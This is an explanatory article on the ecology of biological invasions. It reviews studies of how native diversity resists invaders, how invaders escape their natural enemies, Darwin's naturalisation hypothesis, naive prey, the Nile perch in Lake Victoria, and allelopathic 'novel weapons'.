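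A survey in China found both patterns at the same sites. For *Native Plant Diversity Provides Resistance to Invasion by an Alien Species*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) visited 253 river banks and abandoned fields where alligator weed grew, a South American plant that is one of the world's most harmful weeds. Where there were more native species, alligator weed made up a smaller share of the vegetation (a correlation of −0.25), but there were also more species of other introduced plants (a correlation of +0.30). Many newcomers can therefore enter a place even when it is hard for one of them to dominate it.

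### Getting in and taking over

The largest survey of this question, *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* (Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues, 2023), started from records of 471,888 forest plots around the world, 4.9% of which contained at least one non-native tree species. North America and Europe were heavily overrepresented relative to their share of the world's forests, so the team drew a more balanced sample of 17,738 plots. They left out plots with fewer than three tree species, which removed single-species plantations.

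They then asked two questions separately. The first was whether a plot contained any non-native trees. Human activity predicted this better than native diversity did, and plots near shipping ports were more likely to be invaded, probably because more seeds and saplings arrive there and have been arriving for longer. The predictions were not very accurate. Given one invaded and one uninvaded plot, the models would correctly identify the invaded one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

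The second question was how severely the roughly 3,500 plots with non-native trees were invaded. Native diversity was the best predictor of severity, and distance to a port no longer had a clear effect. Plots were less severely invaded when their native trees spanned more of the evolutionary tree or a wider range of traits such as height, wood density and root depth. Simply counting native species gave similar results.

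The strength of this finding depends on how "severe" is defined. The models explained nearly 70% of the variation in the non-native share of tree species. But a single non-native species makes up a third of the species in a plot with three and only a twentieth in a plot with twenty, so some of the relationship with native diversity is built into the measure. Delavaux and colleagues say their statistical method overcomes this problem because it uses species counts rather than the proportion alone. They also measured the non-native share of basal area, the total cross-sectional area of the trunks, which is closer to what most people would mean by a takeover. The models explained only 7% to 14% of the variation in that share. Native diversity seems to limit how much of a forest newcomers occupy, but most of the difference between forests has other causes.

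Researchers also cannot easily tell from a survey whether diversity limits invaders or invaders reduce diversity. Delavaux and colleagues checked this with plots that foresters had measured more than once and that started with no non-native trees. They estimated that losses of native diversity after invasion could account for at most about 10% of the apparent resistance. The main results also held in protected areas with little human activity, where planting and logging are less likely to distort them.

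The split between entry and severity may be too simple. In *Stage dependence of Elton's biotic resistance hypothesis of biological invasions*, Guo, Pyšek and colleagues (2024) examined 12,056 plant communities in the Czech Republic and grouped introduced plants by how far each had advanced from introduction through establishment to spread. Communities with more species, or with a wider range of traits, mostly had fewer introduced plants. But the strength of this relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed from one stage to the next. Two studies of the same communities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Elton's idea if one counted every introduced plant and the other counted only those that were spreading.

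### Who arrives first

In most of these experiments the natives had a head start. *Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants* tested natives and invaders planted at the same time, and found no clear sign that the number of native species affected how large the invaders grew or whether they flowered. The paper notes that this doesn't settle the question for established communities. Natives planted on the same day as the invader have had no time to take up the nutrients or shade the ground. Every mixture also had the same number of native plants, so those with more species may not have captured more resources in total.

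Liu and colleagues ran two experiments with alligator weed, one with the native species planted first and one with the weed planted first. In the first, they sowed 100 one-square-metre plots with between 2 and 12 native species and thinned each plot to 48 native plants. A few months after sowing, they planted a five-centimetre cutting of alligator weed in the middle of each plot. Over three years, the weed made up a smaller share of the vegetation in plots with more native species. Its weight did not depend on native richness in the first year, but was lower in richer plots in the second and third.

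In the other experiment, the weed had a head start. The team planted 48 cuttings of it in each of 120 large pots and waited until it covered half the surface. They then sowed 1,200 seeds into most of the pots, divided among 2 to 12 native species. In the first year the weed weighed more in the pots with more native species, but by the second year it weighed less in those pots, so diverse natives could still restrain an invader that had arrived before them. The two experiments differed in many ways besides the order of arrival, so Liu and colleagues could not use them to measure how much the head start mattered. They cite restoration work with seeds in which the early arrival of natives was crucial.

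Competition from native plants is the most likely reason that richer plots resisted newcomers better. Plots with more native species had a greater total weight of native plants, but leaf damage and the effects of the soil were about the same, so insects and soil organisms did not seem to explain the difference.

### Bacteria in the gut

Resident microbes help protect their host against incoming ones, a similar effect that medical researchers call colonisation resistance. Losing this protection is one reason people can become more vulnerable to gut infections after taking antibiotics. Frances Spragge and colleagues (2023), in *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking*, grew human gut bacteria with two disease-causing bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Salmonella*. Single species of gut bacteria gave little or no protection. Mixtures with more species gave more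 protection because together the species used up the nutrients the newcomer needed. Protection also depended on the mixture including certain species, even though those species gave almost no protection alone.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that richer communities were easier to invade. The results probably differ because the communities became rich in different ways. Spragge and colleagues chose which species to combine, so a richer mixture consumed a wider range of nutrients. In Hu and colleagues' wells, conditions such as fluctuating populations made communities richer and also helped newcomers.

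### Resistance over time

Experiments on plants are mostly short. Half of those in Sheppard and colleagues' analysis with a known duration lasted 28 weeks or less, and resistance was weaker in the longer ones. But introduced plants may live alongside residents for centuries, and the species in the analysis had been in their new regions for 6 to 523 years. Among species present for up to about 200 years, resistance was weaker against those that had been there longer. Beyond about 200 years, it was stronger again.

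Sheppard and colleagues suggest why, using a mathematical model with 30 types of invader, which multiply at different rates, and 30 types of native enemy, which differ in how readily they attack the invaders. The fastest-growing invaders soon dominate, which weakens resistance. Resistance recovers later, as the most effective enemies become common. The team expects competition to produce a similar pattern.

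Real plants show some of the necessary changes. In the United States, a small native grass, *Vulpia microstachys*, has evolved to compete better for the resources that an introduced brome grass uses. Garlic mustard, a European plant that suppresses its neighbours with toxins, makes less of them in its older American populations. A build-up of enemies that attack the introduced plants could add to the effect.

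The 200-year figure is uncertain. The curve barely reached statistical significance, and it compares different species rather than following any one of them through time. Plants introduced three centuries ago may also differ from recent arrivals. If early settlers mostly brought crops and medicinal herbs, and later gardeners preferred vigorous ornamentals, the older arrivals might be weaker competitors regardless of how residents adapted. Of two earlier studies that used the same approach, one found that resistance rose steadily with time and the other found no relationship.

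### Why resistance rarely excludes a newcomer

Two features of the experiments could make exclusion look rarer than it is. A plant population that is slowly dying out will often still be there after 28 weeks, and only 8 of the 240 experiments measured population growth, as the growth-when-rare test requires. In those 8, competition had a stronger effect on population growth than it had on survival, growth or reproduction taken separately. Researchers also tend to choose plants already known as successful invaders, as they did in 166 of the experiments, and people seldom notice the species that residents keep out altogether.

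Even so, strong resistance often fails to exclude a newcomer, because a species that reproduces fast enough can lose most of its offspring and still increase. Suppose an annual plant leaves 20 surviving offspring on bare ground, and residents reduce this by 90%. Each plant still leaves two. Ten founders would have over a million descendants after 4 years on bare ground, or after 17 years among the residents, if nothing else stops them. The residents only delay this plant, and would have to reduce its offspring by at least 95% to prevent any increase. The same meadow could exclude a weaker plant that leaves only 1.5 offspring on bare ground, since a 40% reduction would be enough to make it die out.

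Residents also reduce the numbers that a newcomer eventually reaches, as in the earlier competition equations. After three years, alligator weed in Liu and colleagues' field plots was scarcer where there were more native species, but it had not yet reached its eventual level. Its share of the vegetation was still rising at every level of richness, and the researchers think it could become dominant. At the natural sites they surveyed, it already made up 57% of the plant cover on average.

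## Do newcomers succeed because they left their enemies behind?

Sheppard and colleagues found that the herbivores and leaf diseases introduced plants meet after arriving tend to hold them back. But a newcomer also leaves enemies behind, and if it loses more enemies than it gains, it may do better than it did at home.

The enemy release hypothesis is that this advantage explains much of the success of invasive species. Elton's Californian eucalyptus trees are an early example. The ecologists Keane and Crawley gave the idea its best-known modern statement, for plants, in 2002. It works as a chain of four claims, and each needs a different test:

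- Enemies keep the species scarcer in its native range than it would otherwise be. Researchers can test this by protecting some individuals from their enemies there and measuring how much better they do.
- Few of these enemies travel with the species. Here researchers count the enemies in both ranges.
- Enemies in the new range attack the newcomer less than they attack its competitors. The test is to measure damage to newcomers and residents that live side by side.
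- The newcomer's population grows more as a result. The best test is to remove enemies in both ranges and see whether this helps more in the native one.

Evidence that a species left its enemies behind doesn't show that it benefited. A tree might leave all of its leaf beetles behind, for example, and gain nothing because the beetles never ate enough to do it much harm.

### Counting the missing enemies

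The second claim has strong support. Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues (2003), in *Introduced species and their missing parasites*, studied 26 animal species and found twice as many kinds of parasite in native populations as in introduced ones. Torchin and Mitchell (2004), in *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals*, report that native populations had an average of 16 kinds of parasite, mostly worms, and that only three of these reached the new range. The newcomers then picked up about three new kinds, a quarter of the number they had lost, for a total of about six. The share of individuals infected was also less than half that in native populations.

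Mitchell and Power made a similar count in 2003 for 473 European plants that now grow wild in the United States. The 401 that are not crops had escaped 98% of the rusts, smuts and powdery mildews that infect them in Europe. Even after picking up some new ones, they had 90% fewer kinds of these fungi than in Europe. But the 473 plants had only 24% fewer kinds of virus, perhaps because viruses are less restricted to particular hosts.

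Newcomers can lose their enemies for several reasons. A small group of founders may not carry every parasite, and they may travel at a stage of life that carries no infection. Some parasites need two or more host species in turn, and one of those may not live in the new place. A disease can also die out after arrival because too few hosts live close enough together to pass it on. Repeated introductions give parasites more chances, which may be why introduced black rats had 38% of their native parasites, about twice the average share.

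Counts of this kind can mislead. Biologists know of more diseases in species that are widespread or well studied, so a fair comparison has to correct for range size and how much each species has been studied. A count also doesn't show how common each enemy is. The campion *Silene latifolia*, a European wildflower, has the same smut fungus in its native and introduced ranges, so a simple count would show no escape, but the fungus was present in 36% of the native populations and only 8% of the introduced ones.

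### Damage at home and abroad

Damage is a more direct measure of what enemies do, and here the evidence conflicts. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) studied 16 European plants that are now widespread in south-eastern Australia. At five sites in Europe and seven in Australia, the lead author made 11,600 estimates by eye of how much of a leaf herbivores had damaged. The plants had 6.55 times as much damage in Europe as in Australia (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species had more damage in Europe, but the difference was statistically clear for only half.

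*Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory* (Galmán, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) found that herbivores had damaged about 5% of the average plant, whether it was native or not. Researchers in 34 countries used one protocol to survey 788 populations of 503 plant species. Most of this comparison is between different species, but ten species had populations in both their native and introduced ranges, and those showed no difference either.

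Galmán and colleagues suggest that release may matter early in an invasion and then fade, since nearly all the non-native species in their survey were long established. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the plants in the Australian study still had little damage after more than a century there. The choice of species and places probably matters too. The Australian study covers small herbs on one pair of continents, while the global survey includes trees and shrubs but has only ten species that can be compared between their native and introduced ranges.

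### Old home or new neighbours

These studies make two kinds of comparison. The first compares a species' introduced and native populations and shows whether the species is better off than before. The second compares the newcomer with the native species around it and shows whether it has an advantage over its competitors.

The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose insects eat 20% of a plant's leaves at home and 6% in its new range. If they eat 10% of its new neighbours' leaves, the plant has gained by both measures. But if they eat only 3% of the neighbours' leaves, the plant has escaped most of the damage it suffered at home and is still at a disadvantage. A plant that loses 4% of its leaves in both ranges has escaped no damage by moving, but it has an advantage if its new neighbours lose 10%. The comparison with neighbours is therefore the better guide to whether enemies help a newcomer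 displace residents, while the comparison with home shows whether the move caused the advantage.

Zeng, Schembri and colleagues (2023), in *How strong is enemy release?*, compiled 691 comparisons of introduced populations with either populations of the same species at home or closely related native species nearby. The comparisons covered plants, animals and algae on land and in water. On average, introduced populations experienced 30% as much pressure from enemies as populations at home, but 57% as much as the native species. So the typical newcomer's advantage over its neighbours is smaller than its gain from moving. In 36% of the comparisons, the introduced population faced more pressure from enemies. Enemy release was greater for molluscs and fish than for insects and algae.

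Botanical gardens grow plants from all over the world in one place, so non-native plants can be compared with native neighbours on a large scale. *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants* (Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,752 species in 15 European gardens. Non-native plants had less chewing damage than native ones, but the difference was clear only for species that had not established themselves in the wild in the garden's country. There was only very weak evidence of lower damage for non-native species that had.

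If release from enemies allowed plants to establish, the established ones should have had the least damage. Ivison and colleagues suggest instead that release is temporary and shrinks as a plant becomes common and joins the resident community. Their data don't settle the matter, because a direct comparison showed no clear difference in damage between the two groups of non-native plants.

### Why fewer enemies need not mean more growth

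Zeng and colleagues found weaker enemy release the closer the measurements came to the newcomer's actual success. Release was strong when researchers counted kinds of enemy, intermediate when they measured damage, and not statistically significant when they measured fitness, meaning how well the hosts survived, grew or reproduced. This does not prove that release has no effect on fitness, but a large loss of enemies clearly doesn't bring an equally large gain in fitness.

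One reason is that enemies differ in how much harm they do. Torchin and Mitchell express the benefit of losing parasites as a difference between two sums:

Release = sum of (abundance × harm) for each parasite in the native range − sum of (abundance × harm) for each parasite in the introduced range

Suppose a fish has ten kinds of parasite at home. Nine of them reduce its growth by 1 unit each and the tenth reduces it by 30, for a total burden of 39 units. If the fish brings only the tenth with it, it loses 90% of its kinds of parasite but only 23% of the burden. If it leaves only the tenth behind, it loses 10% of the kinds but 77% of the burden. In 2004 Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in this calculation.

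A population may also be limited by something other than its enemies. If a shrub drops 1,000 seeds on ground with room for ten seedlings, the number of shrubs will be the same whether or not insects eat half the seeds. Enemies generally have weaker effects on land plants in their native ranges than on marine organisms or freshwater plants, yet most experiments on enemy release use land plants.

Marram grass, a European dune plant, has invaded California, where it has 33% fewer kinds of harmful root fungi and 90% fewer kinds of harmful root worms than in the Netherlands. But soil experiments found that escaping these enemies gave the grass no growth advantage.

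Soapbush, a tropical American shrub, is one of the best cases for the hypothesis. In its native Costa Rica it grows only in the open, but in Hawaii it also invades shaded forest. Torchin and Mitchell describe an experiment in which DeWalt and colleagues kept insects and fungi off soapbush leaves in both habitats in both places. This improved growth and survival only in the shaded forest of Costa Rica. So enemies appear to keep soapbush out of the forest in Costa Rica, and their absence appears to let it into the forest in Hawaii, although escaping them made no difference in the open.

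The type of enemy also matters. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* reports tests of tansy from Europe and Canada goldenrod from North America, which have invaded each other's continents. Tansy escaped harm from insects but not from soil organisms, and its escape depended on whether goldenrod was present. Goldenrod escaped harm from soil organisms but not from insects, with or without competition. A study of leaf damage alone would have missed goldenrod's escape.

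Competition may also determine whether a plant benefits from escaping its enemies. In a greenhouse study by Goossens and colleagues (2026), release from enemies mattered only in communities with few species. Possibly the plants in a more diverse community take up most of the light and nutrients, leaving a newcomer little to grow on even if its leaves are undamaged. If so, a newcomer may sometimes need both low diversity and release from enemies to succeed.

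Evidence is mixed on whether the most troublesome species have lost more of their enemies. Among harmful European plants in the United States, those that had lost a larger share of their diseases appeared on more official lists of damaging weeds, but this is only a correlation. *No release for the wicked* (Schultheis, Berardi and Lau, 2015) compared invasive plants with native and non-invasive introduced plants in the same region. It found that release from enemies changed over time and was not associated with invasiveness.

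### New enemies and new defences

A newcomer's advantage from escaping its enemies may shrink as local enemies begin to attack it or its old ones arrive. *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010) examined 124 European plants that grow wild in the United States. Plants introduced 400 years ago had six times as many kinds of fungal and viral disease as those introduced 40 years ago. The team adjusted for how intensively scientists had studied each plant. Widespread plants and those with a history of farming also had more diseases, while height, leaf type and tolerance of poor soil mattered much less.

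Animals can accumulate enemies in the same way. Across five introduced populations of the European green crab, time since introduction accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the number of parasite species, although five populations is a very small sample.

Damage may not change over time in the same way as the number of enemies. A 2007 meta-analysis by Hawkes, which Xirocostas and colleagues cite, found that release was greater in plants introduced less than 50 years earlier. Plants that had been present for 50 to 200 years had about as much damage as in their native range. Xirocostas and colleagues found no relationship between damage and time since introduction, but they had no recent arrivals to compare with the old ones, so they could not have detected a loss of release in the first few decades. Their data do show that release can last more than a century.

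Meanwhile the newcomer may evolve. Toxins and tough leaves use resources that a plant could otherwise put into growth and seeds. Where its enemies are missing, individuals that put less into defence should leave more offspring, so over generations the population should grow faster and defend itself less. Blossey and Nötzold proposed this in 1995. If they are right, release has a delayed benefit as well as an immediate one, but it also makes the newcomer more vulnerable to its old enemies if they arrive later.

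Horseweed, a North American plant that has invaded much of the world, does not fit this prediction. In *Eco-evolutionary shifts in interactions between a globally invasive plant*, Sheng, Rosche and colleagues (2026) sampled 17 native and 17 introduced populations and found more kinds of probable disease-causing fungi with the introduced plants. However, a larger proportion of those fungi were in the soil around the roots rather than inside them.

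The team then grew plants from both ranges in a greenhouse, in soil from the native range, and later grew new seedlings in the soil each group had altered. Soil organisms suppressed the introduced plants less, even though those plants had encouraged more harmful fungi around their roots. Sheng and colleagues infer that the introduced populations have become better defended. Most of the fungi were generalists, which attack many kinds of plant, so horseweed could not have escaped the threat by moving. It may have succeeded more because it copes with new enemies than because it lost old ones.

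### Biological control

People sometimes try to reverse enemy release by introducing an enemy of a pest, a practice called biological control. Lafferty, Smith and colleagues note in *The Role of Infectious Diseases in Natural Communities* that such programmes allow a comparison before and after the enemy arrives. This comparison is valuable because the pest stays in one place, where the main change is the enemy's arrival. Comparing a plant's native and introduced ranges is less clear because they also differ in climate, soil and competitors.

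Prickly pear in Australia is the classic success. By the 1920s these American cacti had overrun more than 20 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales. In 1926 the authorities began releasing an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat the cactus from inside. Competing plants had not stopped the cactus, but within about a decade the caterpillars had destroyed most of the dense stands.

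Results elsewhere vary. A meta-analysis by Stiling and Cornelissen, which Xirocostas and colleagues cite, found that biological control can reduce the weight and reproduction of weeds by more than 80%. But it has also failed in many parts of the world, and some weeds did not decline even after their old enemies arrived.

Successful biological control shows that an enemy can limit a newcomer, but not that the newcomer first spread because it lacked that enemy. The main prickly pear in Australia came from around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, where the Argentine moth did not then live. The moth was therefore a new enemy that the cactus had no history of defending itself against. Galmán and colleagues found that the established newcomers in their survey had about as much damage as native plants. They argue that successful biological control may therefore push damage above its natural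 level instead of restoring the damage the plant escaped.

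## Do newcomers need an empty niche, or does being different suffice?

A newcomer that has left its enemies behind still needs something to live on. Biologists often explain a successful invasion by supposing that the newcomer filled an empty niche, but they disagree about whether empty niches can exist.

### Can a niche be empty?

The answer depends partly on how "niche" is defined. In 1917 the American zoologist Joseph Grinnell used the word to mean something close to a species' habitat, and in 1927 Elton used it for a species' position in the food web. In both senses a niche can be vacant, as when an island has rabbits but nothing that eats them. In 1957 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined the niche as the range of conditions and resources in which a particular species lives. By that definition every niche belongs to a species and none can be empty, although Hutchinson himself wrote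 about empty niches.

The empty-niche explanation can also be circular. If the only evidence for an empty niche is that a newcomer succeeded, the niche doesn't explain the success.

Both problems shrink if biologists instead look, before any newcomer arrives, for resources that residents do not use or use poorly. John Lawton and colleagues, for example, found that far more insect species feed on bracken, a widespread fern, in some regions than in others. Where few species eat it, parts of the plant probably go unused. Similarly, one kind of sea fish may carry about 30 species of parasite on its gills, while another of similar size and from a similar habitat carries none. Neither comparison proves that another species could move in, because the plant or fish with fewer species on it may be better defended.

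A newcomer can use what residents leave or take what they already use. In a pond where snails scrape algae off the stones but nothing eats the floating algae, a mussel that filters the water would eat what the snails don't and might hardly affect them. A new snail that scraped the stones more thoroughly would eat the residents' food and could starve them. In the terms introduced earlier, the mussel gets in through a niche difference and the new snail through a fitness difference. Many newcomers do some of both.

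### Darwin's two predictions

Biologists can rarely measure every resource that a species uses, so they often rely on ancestry as a rough guide. Close relatives tend to need similar things and tolerate similar conditions. Newcomers closely related to the residents might therefore do well because the place suits them, or badly because the residents compete with them. Biologists trace both predictions to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859).

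In the text on Darwin Online, Darwin wrote that success for introduced plants related to native ones "might have been expected", since people commonly thought native plants were specially adapted to their own country. But the evidence seemed to point the other way. A manual of plants in the northern United States listed 260 introduced species that had established themselves, from 162 genera (groups of closely related species), and 100 of those genera had no native members there. Biologists now call the expected pattern the pre-adaptation hypothesis and the observed one Darwin's naturalisation hypothesis.

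The manual's figures can't settle the question. Most of the world's plant genera have no native species in the northern United States, so even a random selection of foreign plants would mostly belong to genera new to the region. A fair test has to compare introduced species that succeeded with those that failed, or at least abundant ones with scarce ones.

### How the answer changes with scale and stage

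Ma, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Different effects of invader-native phylogenetic relatedness on invasion success and impact*, pooled the existing tests. Newcomers more closely related to the natives tended to be less successful at the local scale, as expected if close relatives compete more, but relatedness made no difference at the regional scale. As in the invasion paradox, differences in soil and climate may hide the effects of competition over larger areas.

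The advantage of being different may be visible only over short distances. *Evidence for environmental filtering and limiting similarity depends on spatial scale* (Perez‐Navarro, Shepherd and colleagues, 2025) uses 33 years of records from 26 abandoned fields in Minnesota. It compares each plant with the plants around it, by ancestry and by seven traits, including height, leaf area and seed weight. In plots of half a square metre, species whose traits differed more from their neighbours' covered more ground, which is a sign of competition. Across sites of about 40 square metres, species with similar traits covered more, though this was not clear for introduced species on their own.

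Comparing plants by ancestry gave a different result from comparing them by traits. Introduced plants covered more ground among close relatives at both scales. Relatedness and traits were only weakly linked in these fields, so ancestry was a poor substitute for measuring how the plants differed. A newcomer might do best if it tolerates the local conditions as its relatives do but gets its resources differently. A study of fish reports this combination in its title: *Exotic fishes that are phylogenetically close but functionally distant to native fishes are more likely to establish*.

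In Minnesota, traits, ancestry, soil, time and the other measured conditions together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in plant cover in the small plots and 18% at the larger sites. *A phylogenetic analysis of the British flora* found no effect of relatedness on whether introduced plants became invasive, even in plots of 4 to 10 square metres. Those plots may still be too large to reveal competition between small plants, by Perez‐Navarro and colleagues' reasoning. But *Evaluating Darwin's Naturalization Hypothesis in Experimental Plant Assemblages* also found that relatedness did not determine which plants colonised experimental mixtures.

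The answer also changes as an invasion proceeds. Omer, Fristoe and colleagues (2022), in *The role of phylogenetic relatedness on alien plant success*, followed plants introduced to Southern Africa through three stages:

| Stage | Plants more likely to reach it |
|---|---|
| People introduce the plant for cultivation | distant relatives of the native plants |
| The introduced plant establishes itself in the wild | close relatives |
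| The established plant becomes invasive | distant relatives |

Perhaps gardeners and farmers wanted plants unlike the local ones, the climate then eliminated many of the unsuitable ones, and competition or shared enemies held back the remaining relatives of natives. The study shows the reversals but not their causes. Because of these reversals, a single comparison of invasive plants with natives could mislead by mixing people's choices with the plants' later success.

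How closely newcomers are related to natives also varies with geography. *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene* finds that, over large regions, introduced plants are not unusually distant relatives of the native ones on average, although Africa, Australasia and the Pacific are exceptions. *A latitudinal gradient in Darwin's naturalization conundrum at the global scale* reports that established newcomers are more closely related to natives at higher latitudes, where a harsh climate may exclude plants that lack the right adaptations.

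### Do unfamiliar newcomers do more harm?

A newcomer can enter easily and do little damage, so its effect on the residents needs a separate test. *Distinctiveness magnifies the impact of biological invaders in aquatic ecosystems* (Ricciardi and Atkinson, 2004) examined established invaders in seven lakes, rivers and stretches of coast. It counted an invader as high-impact if there was evidence that it had contributed to a decline of more than 80% in at least one native species. It then checked whether each invader's genus already had a native species there.

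In the North American Great Lakes, 16 of the 20 high-impact invaders came from genera new to the system, compared with 35 of the 115 other invaders. That means 31% of the invaders from new genera were high-impact, against 5% of those with a native relative in the same genus. Coming from a new genus greatly raised the risk, but most such invaders still had no known severe effect. High-impact invaders came from new genera more often than other invaders did in all seven systems, though the difference was negligible in Chesapeake Bay (5 of 7 compared with 45 of 64).

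The method has weaknesses. Its "low-impact" invaders included species whose effects nobody had tested. If biologists study strange newcomers more closely, they will find more of the damage those newcomers do. Ricciardi and Atkinson also left out systems with very few high-impact invaders or shared genera, including the North, Baltic and Mediterranean seas.

Their example of the zebra mussel suggests how unfamiliarity can cause harm. This Eurasian mussel attaches itself to hard surfaces, including the shells of other mussels. North America has more species of freshwater mussel than anywhere else, but they had never lived with such an animal, and it has wiped out many of their populations. Biologists have rarely reported such losses from European lakes and rivers, where the native fauna had encountered zebra mussels or their relatives during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. The diversity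 of North America's mussels did not protect them, because none of those species had exposed the others to this kind of threat.

Studies of plants often point the opposite way. *Closely related aliens lead to greater extinction risk* (Pouteau, van Kleunen and Strasberg, 2023) describes a 2015 study by Li and colleagues of 480 plots in New Jersey, which found that over 40 years, native plants were more likely to disappear from a plot if they were close relatives of the invaders. Pouteau and colleagues then examined 1,407 pairs of native and invasive plants in which experts had listed the invader as a threat to the native. Natives threatened by closer relatives had a higher risk of extinction worldwide. The pattern was clear for oceanic islands, but not for continents or for Hawaii analysed alone, which supplied half of the pairs.

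That evidence is also limited, because the threat assessments mostly rest on expert judgement and 90% of the native plants faced other dangers, such as farming or building. But modern coexistence theory would predict the finding if the harm comes from competition.

These results conflict less if we separate competition from predation and other direct attacks. Being different should reduce the harm a newcomer does as a competitor, but it may increase the harm it does as a predator or parasite, because its victims lack suitable defences. Ricciardi and Atkinson did not separate these kinds of harm, so their data can't confirm this explanation. Differences in scale may also explain some of the conflict. Ma and colleagues found that newcomers with stronger effects tended to be more closely related to the natives at local scales but more distantly related at regional scales.

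### Prey that do not recognise a predator

Biologists call an animal naive if it lacks an effective response to an unfamiliar enemy. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* describes naivety as a matter of degree. Some prey do not recognise the new predator, while others recognise it but respond in the wrong way. For example, a small animal that freezes when it sees a hawk may be easy prey for a hunter that follows scent.

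Paolucci et al. (2013) pooled studies of predators and plant-eaters from around the world and found that introduced species harmed native populations more than native predators and plant-eaters did. The native populations' naivety about the newcomers could explain part of this difference, but so could the newcomers' larger appetites or their escape from their own enemies.

Newcomers can benefit from their prey's inexperience but suffer from their own. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* reports experiments in which native clams did not recognise a recently introduced Asian shore crab as a predator. The crab recognised one of its own native predators but defended itself poorly. In a field experiment that tethered crabs of three species for 24 hours, predators ate all the Asian shore crabs, but only one young crab of a native species and one of a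 species introduced long before. Tethered crabs cannot escape, so the experiment shows relative danger better than natural death rates.

A native species can lose its naivety if it survives long enough to learn or evolve. According to *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, animals have stopped recognising predators after only 130 years without them, and have regained that recognition within one generation of the predators' return. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* reports that a vulnerable native mammal in Australia recognises a predator that people introduced long ago.

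Experience with one predator may also prepare prey for a similar one. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, did not recognize dogs as a threat on an island but did on the mainland, where they had lived with dingoes. The evidence from Pacific lizards is mixed. In one study, lizards that had lived with Pacific rats for about 3,000 years also avoided black rats, which arrived later. In another, lizards responded to the smell of Pacific rats but not of black rats or cats.

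### The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

The Nile perch, an African predator that can grow to nearly two metres, shows that a newcomer can overwhelm a species-rich community. People introduced it to Lake Victoria in the 1950s and early 1960s to improve the fishing. The lake then had perhaps 500 species of cichlid, mostly small fish that lived nowhere else and had evolved many ways of feeding. The perch stayed fairly scarce for about two decades, then multiplied rapidly around 1980 as the cichlids collapsed. Ricciardi and Atkinson link its introduction to the disappearance of nearly 200 species.

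The lake already had fish-eaters, including predatory cichlids and catfish, but no open-water predator as large as the perch. Ricciardi and Atkinson describe the cichlids as naive to it. The cichlids had divided the lake's algae, insects, snails and other foods among themselves, which might have made it hard for another small fish to find enough food, but the perch ate the cichlids. It also harmed native predators, which had depended on the same prey.

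Some researchers put more of the blame on pollution. For decades, nutrients from farms and settlements had been washing into the lake and feeding algae. The algae used up oxygen as they decayed, leaving too little in deep water for many fish. The water also became cloudy. Females of some cichlid species recognise males of their own species by colour, so in cloudy water species interbred and became less distinct. These changes began before the perch became abundant, and could have eliminated some species without it.

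In Lake Nabugabo, a small lake nearby, native fish also declined after people introduced the perch, while neighbouring lakes without perch kept more of their native species. When heavy fishing reduced the perch in Lake Victoria in the 1990s, some cichlids recovered even though the water was still polluted. Predation therefore seems to have been a major cause of the collapse, but it can't account for every lost species. The cichlids may have held the perch back at first by eating its young or competing with them. If so, fishing and pollution would have weakened the lake's resistance to the perch by reducing the cichlids.

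### Chemicals that residents have never met

Some plants release chemicals that suppress their neighbours, which biologists call allelopathy. The ecologist Ragan Callaway and colleagues proposed the novel weapons hypothesis, which holds that certain invasive plants succeed because their chemicals are new to the resident plants, which have not evolved tolerance to them. It predicts that these invaders harm their new neighbours more than their old ones.

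Callaway and Erik Aschehoug tested this in 2000 with diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian plant that has invaded western North America. They grew it in pots with American grasses and with closely related Eurasian ones, and it suppressed the American grasses more. They also treated some pots with activated carbon, which absorbs many chemicals that roots release. The carbon weakened knapweed's effect on the American grasses, as expected under the hypothesis. Later researchers pointed out that activated carbon can also change the supply of nutrients, so a plant may grow better with it for reasons unrelated to root chemicals.

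Researchers also disagreed about catechin, a chemical from the roots of spotted knapweed, another invader. Early experiments suggested that it was highly toxic to American plants, but Blair and colleagues later found far too little of it in soil to explain the knapweed's success. Catechin may still act through soil microbes. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* describes an experiment in which catechin slowed nitrification (the conversion of ammonium to nitrate by bacteria) much more in soil from the invaded range than in soil from the plant's home range. That fits the hypothesis, although slower nitrification does not necessarily harm the knapweed's competitors more than the knapweed itself.

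*Multiple invasive species affect germination, growth, and photosynthesis of native weeds* describes a disagreement over how to test for allelopathy, the effect of chemicals from one plant on another. Some researchers insist on isolating each chemical, while others prefer extracts of whole plant tissue because several chemicals may act together. But an extract can expose seedlings to more of these chemicals than they would meet in a field. Singh and Daehler (2023), in *Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact*, pooled experiments on grasses and found some support for allelopathy playing a role in invasions.

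A toxic plant can also succeed where its chemicals are not new. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* discusses *Tithonia diversifolia*, a Central American plant that suppresses others with chemicals and has invaded parts of Asia and Africa. In its native range too, it forms dense stands that exclude most other plants, even though its neighbours there have had a long time to adapt, so novelty cannot be the whole explanation. *Resource competition in plant invasions* notes that plants which produce more of these chemicals under intense competition may also stunt their own species.

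### Do newcomers consume more?

A newcomer doesn't need an empty niche if it is better than the residents at getting the food they eat. *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts* (Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 pairs of introduced and native animals from 52 studies, mostly freshwater crustaceans and fish. In each study, researchers offered both species the same food at different densities and measured how much each ate.

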